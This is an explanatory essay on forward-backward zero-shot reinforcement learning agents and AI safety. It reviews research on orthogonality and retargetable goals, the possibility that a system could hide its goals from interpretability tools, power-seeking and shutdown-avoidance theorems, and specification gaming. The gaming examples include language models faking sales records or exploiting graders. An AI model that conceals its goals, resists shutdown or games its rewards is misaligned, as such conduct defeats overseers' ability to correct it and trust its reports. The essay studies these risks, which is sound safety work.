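The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The thesis is trivially true if developers build an agent around an explicit utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, because they can swap the function and keep everything else.

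Neural networks and people have no such replaceable part, so Armstrong needs other arguments for them. One argument starts with an oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of decisions. Someone could connect it to a less capable AI with any goal G. The less capable AI would use the oracle to predict the consequences of each option, then choose the one that best serves G. The combined system would pursue G with the oracle's full predictive ability. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent system couldn't have goal G must therefore explain why nobody could build or use such an oracle.

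An FB agent has a similar split, since F predicts where policies lead and the task vector determines which outcomes count as good. But Armstrong's thesis is about which agents could exist, and it doesn't imply that anyone can change an existing agent's goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) calls the thesis's claim orthogonality in design and the ability to change an existing agent's goal orthogonality at runtime, which a retargetable agent needs. Armstrong also offers the thesis as a warning to developers that they can't count on a capable system having good goals.

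Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a way to get runtime orthogonality from a network not designed for it. The proposal, "retarget the search", assumes that advanced networks will develop a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and returns a plan. It also assumes that their internal concepts will include something close to what people want to aim them at, such as the user's intention. With good enough tools for reading a network, developers would find that concept and make it the goal of the search process. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem but not the problem of choosing a target. Wentworth also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

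A third approach starts from systems that don't pursue goals by default. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* defines a goal-agnostic system by two conditions. It has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and a random sample of its behavior has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimizer that resists correction. The main example is a language model trained to predict text. It can continue a chess game as a strong player would, but only when the text calls for strong play.

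The argument that training produces such systems is relevant to FB. Suppose a network learns to predict the moves of a chess player and an antichess player, who tries to lose pieces. If the network carries the preference for losing pieces over into ordinary chess, its predictions get worse and training corrects them. As it learns to predict a wider range of players and texts, a preference applied to all of them will be wrong for almost all of them.

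FB training creates a similar pressure. When developers draw the directions of task vectors uniformly, z and −z are equally likely and represent opposite rewards. A fixed attraction to s2 would help with one and hurt with the other, so training should tend to remove it. This is an argument by analogy, and it is weaker for versions of FB that draw half of their task vectors from states in the data, because those tasks reward the agent for reaching a state and no matching tasks reward it for staying away.

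Even so, an FB agent isn't goal agnostic in the *FAQ*'s sense. The *FAQ* explicitly says the term doesn't mean "an optimizer with swappable goals", which describes an FB agent well. It also advises against writing optimization targets by hand, because people leave out too much, and recommends letting a language model infer what they left out. An FB agent with a reward function has no comparable way to fill in what is missing. The safety case for goal agnosticism therefore doesn't apply to FB agents, although part of the argument about training does.

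### What goal-specific shortcuts cost

Several objections to Wentworth's proposal concern efficiency. One commenter on the post gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines a search through possible moves with stored endgame solutions and specialized rules for judging which positions are likely to win. Someone could redirect the search toward having as many pawns as possible, but the rules and stored solutions would no longer help. The commenter expects most tasks to have shortcuts like these, so that specialized systems outperform ones that accept any goal.

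Wentworth answered a related objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide for any start and end point. Another participant argued that the systems that win by specializing won't be the general ones people fear most. The first commenter was unpersuaded, because even a general system will be much better at some tasks than others, and "what humans value" may not be among the tasks it is good at.

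FB agents offer some support for both sides. F and B contain knowledge about the environment that is useful for every objective, much as Wentworth would expect. But in the Meta Motivo tests, the specialists earned much more reward than the retargetable model. Retargetability may not account for the whole gap, because Meta Motivo also had to move like a human and the specialists didn't.

*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that being able to pursue any goal takes extra computation and information. A planner can take on any goal but has to search at every step, while an ordinary trained policy is fast but may be useless for a different reward. A flexible agent also has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal because another goal might need it.

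FB trains in advance for a whole family of objectives, and the tradeoff is the limit that Zheng and colleagues identified: a task vector of practical length can't record every difference between objectives. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that foundation models have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they are good at any goal that is plausible given their training data. This seems to describe behavioral foundation models fairly well too.

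### Is there a search to redirect, and could it hide its target?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the important systems will contain a search of the kind Wentworth describes. A network might compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but most of its intelligence would then lie in how it came up with the plans. Changing the standard of comparison wouldn't change how it did so. Wentworth answered that good searches break problems into smaller ones and call themselves on each part, so they already have to accept many goals, and developers would need to replace only the outermost one. Shah agreed that such a design was plausible, but expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training, with search in a minor role.

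Shah's point about plans also applies to FB. The task vector can only select from the policies that training produced, so if none of them can climb stairs, no objective will make the agent do so.

A system that pursued a hidden goal might also disguise it from the tools people use to read its goals. One proposed remedy is to run the tools from the start of training, before the system is capable enough to hide anything. The *FAQ* describes a predictor that develops an easily redirected internal optimizer, whose target then switches from prediction to something else. The predictor would keep predicting well only to avoid correction. The *FAQ* considers this unlikely, because the switch would have to happen too fast for training to correct it and the extra goal would have to leave every prediction as good as before. It offers no experiments to support this.

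Anyone with access to an FB agent's software can read its task vector, but the vector contains only the request. A hidden tendency would have to be in the policy network, which turns the request into movement. Current agents perceive only their own bodies and perhaps some terrain or a box, so they cannot represent the fact that someone is testing them. Deliberate concealment is therefore a concern about much more capable future agents.

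### What forward-backward agents add to the debate

Wentworth's proposal requires people to find where a network stores its goal. FB's developers create that place before training starts. FB is therefore a working but approximate example of runtime orthogonality, and Touati and colleagues define zero-shot RL only for tasks "in a given environment". Because the developers designed FB to keep the goal separate, it is not evidence that other networks develop this separation on their own.

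FB also shows that an agent can be retargetable without a search, since it calculates an action directly from the state and the task vector. This is an advantage over Wentworth's scheme, which fails if the agent has no search. But users have to express their objectives as rewards for states. Wentworth hoped to point an AI at its own concept of what the user intends, and a robot that represents only joints and positions has no such concept.

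### What can remain when training had no reward

An exact FB agent can hardly have a goal of its own. By Touati and Ollivier's optimality theorem, any other tendency could only affect its choice between equally good actions. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1, for example, it could always choose a2 over a1 without losing any reward. Such choices matter because people leave most things out of a reward function. If a user forgot that people get hurt in s2, an agent that preferred a2 would go there every time and still be optimal for the reward it was given.

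Real agents are inexact, which leaves more room for misalignment. The reward prior affects both how an agent handles details that its task vector can't express and how good its policies are. According to Jeen, an FB policy is approximately optimal if its task vector lies within the distribution that developers sampled from during training. For a request outside that distribution, the agent must extrapolate, and its behavior may reflect the tasks it trained on more than the one it was given.

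Developers sometimes add a preference deliberately, such as Meta Motivo's bonus for human-like movement. Suppose the recordings in the three-state world mostly end in s2, and the bonus, after weighting, adds 2.5 to the value of a2 and nothing to the value of a1. The table omits waiting because it is never the best choice in these examples.

| Reward of s0, s1, s2 | F · z for a1 | F · z for a2 | a2 with bonus | Action |
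|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | a1 |
| 0, 1, 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | a1 |
| 0, 1, 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 10.5 | a2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | a2 |

The agent obeys clear requests but overrides weak ones. In the third row, this loses the user 2 of a possible 10 points. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would fix this if the task vector grew with them, but it has no effect if the software rescales every task vector to the same length. A user who knows about the bonus can still make the agent go to s1 by lowering the reward of s2 below 0.75.

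Errors in the learned predictions are harder to assess. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, traces extrapolation errors to training on fixed recordings. Prediction errors seem unable to favor the same action under every objective. If F is wrong by (2, 0) for some action, the error in its Q-value is 2 for the task vector (1, 0) and −2 for the opposite vector (−1, 0), so the action is overrated for the first task and underrated for the second.

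However, F also takes the task vector as an input, so its errors can change with the task. If F is wrong by (2, 0) for the first vector and by (−2, 0) for the second, the Q-value is too high by 2 in both cases. The agent would then favor that action under opposite objectives. Because training spreads inflated values to earlier states, the agent might travel some distance to a state where it can take the action. This follows from how FB calculates values, but finding out whether it happens in a trained agent would take an experiment.

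### When does a tendency count as a goal?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. In its case study, a language model had to find its way across a grid. The researchers compared the model's moves with the best possible ones, then examined its internal activity and found a rough map showing the model's position and the goal. They conclude that behavior alone isn't enough to characterize how an agent represents and pursues its objectives.

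Under Armstrong's informal test, which considers only behavior, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. An FB agent given the task vector for s1 passes this test, but the goal is the user's. To find a goal of the agent's own, a tester also has to vary the objective and look for an outcome that the agent brings about whichever objective it is given.

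The bonus for human-like movement meets this standard. The developers chose it as a second objective, and the agent pursues it under every request, even when it conflicts with what the user wants. It is misaligned whenever the recorded habits are wrong for the situation. The reward prior is closer to a set of assumptions about what users want. It affects the agent's behavior where the request is incomplete or unclear, and a request that the agent can represent accurately should override it.

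Most prediction errors fail the behavioral test for a goal because they affect the agent's behavior differently from task to task. The two-dimensional agent that is blind to s2 enters it when the user penalizes all three states, as if it wanted to be there. But the same agent goes to s1 if the user offers a reward there, so it has no attraction to s2, though entering s2 could still cause harm. If an agent instead overestimated the value of the same action across objectives, it would seek out that action from many starting points and under many requests. It would then pass the test even though nobody had rewarded the action. Of the possibilities considered here, this is the closest to an unintended goal.

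Reaching the same outcome under many different objectives doesn't prove that an agent has a goal of its own, because those objectives may share a first step. Arguments about power-seeking depend on this possibility.

### Experiments on agents that did have a reward

Two experiments looked for acquired goals in ordinary agents. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt, inspired by Wentworth's proposal, to redirect a small agent. The agent had about 5 million parameters and had trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers first trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict which goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations, because the situation usually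 makes the next sensible goal obvious. Using the probes' results to alter the agent's internal activity didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

The second attempt worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing only cows, while penalizing large changes to the network. They transplanted the weights that changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. But they found no common set of "goal weights" that could make the agent pursue any goal they chose. They think the transplanted weights strengthen reflexes for a particular goal, and they saw no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected.

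This is evidence against the idea that every trained agent stores its goal in an easily located place, but weaker evidence on whether networks can contain a search. *Searching for Goals* cites studies of another agent, trained without a built-in planner, that had learned to search forward from its position and backward from its target. The transplants also required training on each new reward, which a zero-shot agent is supposed to avoid.

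In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an early goal when training moves on to another. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one training stage, and 96 had a second stage, usually with a different goal. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 100 episodes with each of 276 object pairs.

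The agents' choices were consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects. When the researchers scored each object using some of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, agents also still valued features of their first goal, even features that played no part in the second goal.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a certain level and then stops. In a simplified version, that level is 4, every feature starts with a value of 0, and all features are equally easy to learn.

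| Training | Black | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black diamond only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black diamond, then red diamond | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent learned to like red crosses, but nothing in the second stage lowered the value of black diamonds, so it likes both equally. In the third row, the diamond shape already supplies half of the required value, so red gains only 1 instead of 2, and training also raises the value of the diamond shape further. The real agents showed both effects. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages fitted the data almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences. The study also used one type of network, one training algorithm and a single run for each training sequence.

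Neither experiment shows what happens in an FB agent. The agents in both had no input specifying their objective, so they had to encode their goals in their weights. An FB agent has such an input, and its training trains the same network on many objectives at once. The old preference survived in Brown and Young's mazes because nothing in the second stage penalized it, whereas FB training with opposite task vectors does penalize a fixed preference, at least in the states and for the tasks it samples.

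That protection is missing where FB training doesn't sample, and the mechanism in the mazes becomes more relevant. The same is true if developers train an FB agent in stages, for instance on one set of motions and then another. Researchers could test this directly by training two FB agents on the same material in different orders, giving both the same objectives and their opposites, and checking whether either agent prefers what it saw first regardless of the objective it was given.

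## Would most objectives lead such an agent to seek power?

An agent with no goal of its own could still behave as if it had one, if most of the objectives people might give it required the same first step. People with very different plans often begin by earning money, and almost all of them need to stay alive to carry out their plans. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A harmless request could then lead a retargetable agent to behave dangerously, for example by resisting shutdown, even though neither the user nor the agent aimed to cause harm.

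### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of this tendency. They measure the power of a state by how much reward the best policy can earn from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

power of s = (1 − γ) / γ × average of (best total from s on − reward of s)

The formula subtracts the reward of s because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor in front, where γ is the discount, keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

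Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. A state from which the agent can move to any of three end states has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such numbers. Power in this sense is the agent's control over its own future, and it needn't involve control over anyone else.

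The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function is one that rewards being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore count reshuffled versions of a reward function, so they can make claims about "most" of these versions without choosing a particular distribution over reward functions.

### An example with four end states

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action a leads to end state A, in which the agent is off. Action b leads to a junction, where it can choose between end states B, C and D. Only the reward of the end state counts. The first row of the table shows a reward function that favors a, and the other rows show the result of swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D.

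| Reward of A, B, C, D | Change | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3, 1 | none | a |
| 6, 10, 3, 1 | A and B swapped | b |
| 3, 6, 10, 1 | A and C swapped | b |
| 1, 6, 3, 10 | A and D swapped | b |

There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards, and six of them give A the 10. For each of those six, swapping the 10 with any of the other three rewards produces an assignment that favors b. The resulting 18 assignments are all different, because the new position of the 10 identifies the swap. Action b is therefore best in 18 of the 24 assignments, or three quarters, and the same is true of any four distinct rewards.

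The agent takes b because three of the four places where the highest reward could be lie beyond the junction, not because it values the junction for its own sake. In the three-state world, s0 gives the agent the most power, since it can reach all three states from there. Yet the agent stays only if s0 itself has the highest reward, which happens in a third of the orderings. In the other two thirds, it gives up that power at once because it can already reach the state with the highest reward. Most objectives favor gaining power only where the agent needs that power to reach most of the possible outcomes.

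### The general condition

Turner and Tadepalli turned this counting argument into a general theorem about retargetable procedures, whether training runs or finished agents. The theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a large one and requires a number n of reshufflings of the procedure's parameter, such as a list of rewards, that meet three conditions:

- Each reshuffling turns every setting that makes the small set more likely into one that makes the large set more likely.
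- The reshuffled settings are all ones that the procedure could receive.
- Different reshufflings never lead to the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

If these conditions hold, at least n times as many reshuffled versions of any setting favor the large set as favor the small one. In the example, n is 3. If the junction led to 999 end states, n would be 999, and b would be best in 99.9% of the orderings.

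### Aiming for "good enough" doesn't help

One might hope to avoid this tendency by building an agent that doesn't maximize, such as a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes above some threshold. The table shows how several procedures behave across the 24 orderings of the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1.

| How the agent picks an end state | Orderings where b is likelier | Equally likely | Orderings where a is likelier |
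|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random from those worth at least 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| At random from all four | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The third row shows the satisficer. If A is worth 10 or 6, one other end state is also good enough, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. If A is worth 3 or 1, both acceptable end states lie beyond the junction, so it always takes b. Averaged over the orderings, the satisficer takes b three quarters of the time, as often as the maximizer does.

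Turner and Tadepalli proved that the tendency holds for every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utility (the average value when chance is involved) of the available outcomes. The procedure in the last row is the only exception, because it is biased towards A whatever the rewards are.

These procedures select an outcome and then take the actions that lead to it. An agent that instead tossed a coin between a and b would take b only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

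### The agent has to be capable enough

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose the reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because they can show different combinations of rooms, scores and items. A perfect planner would therefore leave the first room under most reward functions.

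Most objectives might not lead a learning algorithm to seek power. DQN explores too poorly to learn how to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards can't make it leave, and the theorem doesn't apply. If an algorithm that can also find a sword a few rooms away stays in the first room for the key there, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, so swapping their values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much better than DQN, to be even more retargetable.

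They didn't train any agents to check this. But their argument does show that harmless behavior in weak agents is poor evidence about capable ones, since a weak agent may avoid seeking power only because it doesn't know how. They also claim that better training methods will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world, which they acknowledge is speculation.

Whether most reward functions favor survival also depends on whether they reward actions or states. Suppose the player has five actions at the start of the game and only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the reward depends on the first action itself, four fifths of the orderings favor one of the four fatal actions. If it depends on where the player ends up, most reward functions favor climbing down and surviving. Users of a forward-backward agent normally reward states, so the second case applies to their requests.

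### What if training has already narrowed down the goals?

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that fit what the agent did in training, because ordinary training doesn't pick a goal from all possible reward functions. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random.

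The agent then faces a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never visited. The rewards of those states did not affect its training, so swapping them still gives a goal consistent with that training.

Suppose shutting down is best under some goal. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some other state and collect that state's reward many times. If its discounted visits to that state add up to more than 1, shutdown can be best only if the shutdown reward is higher than that state's reward. Swapping the two rewards then makes shutdown the worse choice. With n such states, at least n / (n + 1) of the fitting goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states are enough for 90%.

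More states qualify as the agent becomes more far-sighted. With a discount of 0.9, a state qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and stay there. With a discount of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, which are strong. The agent must have learned a goal, no state it saw in training can be reachable from the new situation, and no reward may be negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that expects only negative rewards would prefer to shut down.

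### Are real objectives like reshuffled ones?

The most serious objection is to predicting behavior by counting reward functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reshufflings that favor crime without making crime any more likely.

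The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If ten such states replaced A in the four-state example, b would be best in only 3 out of 13 cases. Anyone who trusts the count would then have to accept that Dreamland is an easy solution to the shutdown problem. One could answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, but one would then have to give up the assumption that every reshuffling deserves equal weight.

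Thorstad adds that an agent could seek power in this technical sense to benefit humanity. The theorems don't show that the agent would take control away from people.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responded to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism by treating reshuffled rewards as a model of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it values one outcome more than another. Under that assumption, Tarsney proved that an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers everything the other does and more.

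Real options are rarely so easy to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of both options for two kinds of agent.

| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
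|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, and one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Reshuffling the values within either row doesn't change these preferences, so even if we have no idea which outcome the agent likes, that doesn't determine which option gives it more useful power. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of every such agent. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, because agents with almost any values would want that.

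Tarsney defends the theorems as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's objectives, and doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Information about how people choose those objectives should override that starting point.

### What follows for forward-backward agents

None of the papers on power-seeking studied forward-backward agents, so applying these results to them is an inference. The simplest case is an exact agent in a small world. Such an agent is a maximizer, so it takes b in three quarters of the orderings.

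FB training provides an actual distribution of objectives, which the counting argument usually lacks. Developers draw the training task vectors from this distribution. If the vectors' directions are uniform and each end state has its own dimension, all four end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so three quarters of the training tasks send the agent to the junction. This affects what the agent practices, but a user who gives A the highest reward will still get a.

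A short task vector breaks the symmetry. Suppose the agent has only two features, "in A" and "in B, C or D". It can't tell the three end states beyond the junction apart, so it can't aim for the best one and gains little from having more options. It compares the reward of A with the average reward of the other three. With rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, it takes b in only half of the orderings, and with rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0, in only a quarter.

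Users also don't assign rewards at random, which could make the tendency stronger or weaker. If every request concerns work that lies beyond the junction, the agent will take b every time. This is realistic, because people mostly ask robots to do things, and a robot can do very few of them while it is off. Thorstad's comparison with a decent person is also less reassuring here. It relies on an agent that has learned good values, whereas an FB agent has only the rewards its user supplies and any preferences its developers added.

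Krakovna and Kramar's result is harder to apply to an FB agent, which gets its objective from the user rather than from a random draw among goals that fit its training. Swapping the rewards of states missing from its training data also does not change its task vector. In a completely new situation, the agent's behavior depends on how its networks extrapolate.

Finally, an agent can seek only the kinds of power that exist in its environment. For Touati and Ollivier's Ms. Pacman agent, this meant avoiding the monsters, which is a very modest case of instrumental convergence. For a humanoid robot, the equivalent may be staying on its feet, since it can do more when standing than when lying down. The humanoids described earlier have no state variable for money, other people's trust or an off switch. If their training data include no examples of anyone switching them off, they can't predict that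 being switched off would reduce their reward, so they have no reason to prevent it.

That would change if developers included shutdown in the training data as an event after which the agent visits no further states. Shutdown would then be worth zero under every objective. If the agent could otherwise reach any of three end states, each equally likely to have a positive or negative reward, shutting down would be best only when all three rewards were negative. The agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown under seven out of eight objectives, unless its developers had also built in a limit that applies under every objective.

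## What happens when the user specifies the wrong objective, or a harmful one?

An agent with no goal of its own can still do harm by correctly pursuing a bad objective. The user may have specified the objective badly or may intend the harm. Making the agent follow its objective more accurately prevents some mistakes, but also makes it more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

### Rewards that don't match the intention

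Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the measure of success but that a system's developers or users didn't intend. One of the best-known cases is from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also awards points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score because they assumed that a high score would mean good racing. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, report that the agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

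The agent maximized its reward correctly. Dharna and colleagues point out that the fault lay in the combination of the reward and the course. Without the lagoon, the same reward probably would not have made the boat circle. They also describe agents in the strategy game *StarCraft II* that researchers rewarded for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so instead of destroying those units, the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again.

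Even an exact forward-backward (FB) agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the user of the three-state world wants the agent to collect an item in s0 once and then go to s1, and gives s0 a reward of 1.2 and s1 a reward of 1. Going to s1 immediately earns 10, and waiting one step first earns 1.2 + 9 = 10.2, but staying in s0 forever earns 12, so the agent never leaves. Lowering the reward of s0 to 0.8 makes the agent leave at once. No reward for s0 reliably makes the agent wait exactly once, because it receives the reward on every visit. The user needs a state that records whether the agent has already collected the item, and the developers would have had to include one before training.

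A reward function can also leave out how the user feels about risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares bets with the same average payoff. A coin flip between winning 10 and losing 1 is worth 4.5 on average, and so is a coin flip between winning 1,000,010 and losing 1,000,001. Most people would see these bets as very different. An FB agent maximizes the expected total, so it would rate them equally and prefer either to a certain 4. A user who wants caution has to build that caution into the reward function, for example by penalizing the worst outcomes more heavily.

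### Mistakes appear later but are quicker to correct

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers can discover such problems during training. Dharna and colleagues describe a developer who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for seeing new screens, to encourage exploration. The agent soon stopped in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and characters, because the animations kept producing screens that counted as new. The developer noticed this, raised the threshold for novelty and retrained the agent, which then began to explore the rest of the map.

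When the user supplies the reward at the time of use, there is no such training run. The user may not discover what a reward function leads to until the robot starts moving, and may know much less than a developer about designing rewards. But the user can correct the objective at once. In the example above, the user sees the agent waiting in s0, sets the reward of s0 to zero and recalculates the task vector, and the agent goes to s1. The *Pokémon* developer had to retrain the agent to make the same kind of correction.

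This trade-off is worthwhile only if someone notices the mistake and can still undo its effects. Waiting in s0 does no lasting damage. But if a user types the rewards in the wrong order and the agent enters s2, it cannot return under any new objective. Quick correction is therefore most useful when mistakes are slow, visible and reversible, and least useful when harm is immediate, as when a robot might injure someone in its first few seconds.

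Zero-shot agents might also find fewer exploits than specialists do. The boat found its lagoon by training on a single reward function, whereas an FB agent can only choose from the policies its training produced, and perhaps none of them times its turns as precisely as the boat did. Touati and Ollivier expect FB to capture broad patterns in a reward function and blur local details. This could hide small exploits from the agent, but it could also hide a small forbidden area next to a goal. There seems to be no published comparison of how often the two kinds of agent exploit the same flawed rewards, so this possible advantage remains a guess.

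### Goals, demonstrations and language

A user can avoid writing rewards, but other ways of setting an objective can introduce different errors. A goal state, for example, doesn't specify the route. If a robot receives only a position on the far side of a room, nothing in its objective makes it walk around something fragile on the way. If B receives the robot's whole pose, the goal also includes details the user may not care about, such as the angle of each elbow.

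Demonstrations contain more information, some of it accidental. Suppose someone in the three-state world hesitates before going to s1, and the recording is s0, s0, s0, s1. With evenly spread data and the averaging method that Tirinzoni and colleagues use, s0 counts three times as much as s1, so the agent stays in s0 forever. The objective depends on when the user stops recording. If the recording had continued for three more steps in s1, the agent would have gone there.

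Most people would probably prefer to give instructions in words. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, argue that rewards are hard to define because people often can't predict the best behavior for a given reward function. An FB agent has no input for language, so their system translates a command in three steps:

1. A video model generates a clip of what the command might look like.
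2. For each frame, the system finds the most similar image in the agent's recorded experience and takes the state stored with it. It also compares the preceding frames, because a single image doesn't show speed.
3. The system calculates a task vector for a policy that visits similar states, without further training.

Sikchi and colleagues prefer imitation to a reward because they think an agent can exploit a reward, whereas matching the behavior in the clip has a single solution. This removes one source of error, but the clip can still show the wrong thing. They acknowledge that the generated frames can also be noisy or impossible for the agent to reproduce. The search for similar images always returns something, so if the agent's experience contains nothing like the command, the agent will imitate the nearest match. However, the user could look at the clip and the matching images before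 the agent moves.

Another approach is to let a model that understands images and text judge how well the agent is doing, but *D&A* (2026) shows how this can fail. The researchers gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot and the instruction "unfold the shirt", which was the opposite of the robot's task. The model wrote a reward function that measured how much the image changed between frames. An agent that maximized this reward would keep things moving, whether or not it unfolded the shirt. According to *D&A*, training on human feedback makes models unlikely to challenge a user's assumptions, so GPT-5.3 assumed that the robot was succeeding. This is a single example, but the researchers also found that existing methods of this kind perform poorly across benchmarks and real tasks.

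*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) combines an instruction with a small set of demonstrations to reduce such errors. Before the agent is trained, the method rewrites the instruction until the model correctly judges success in the demonstrations. The agent then trains on the model's rewards for the improved instruction. The same idea could work for a zero-shot agent, with the model grading stored states. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists problems that remain when rewards come from language, including words that don't correspond well to what the agent observes and hidden biases in the language model, and notes the need to check such rewards for exploits. Even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee the right behavior, because calculating the task vector can distort a correct reward function, as Tu and colleagues showed.

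### What deployed language models do with flawed objectives

Language models also receive their tasks when they are used, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly for specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model has information showing that the grading program checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. It can report the problem or make up an answer. In another setting, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

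Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often. Allowing models to give up on a task, or telling them not to exploit particular flaws, substantially reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it. Many of the models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. This suggests that language models pick up part of this tendency in training. An FB agent can exploit a flawed reward without any such tendency, because it only maximizes the stated reward. Its user also can't add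 "and don't exploit the grading program" to the request, and instead has to find rewards that rule out the exploit.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The prompts didn't explain the objective or the safety rules, so the result shows that the models failed to infer an unstated rule. An FB agent is in a similar position when a user leaves a prohibition out of the reward function, and it has even less information from which to infer the rule.

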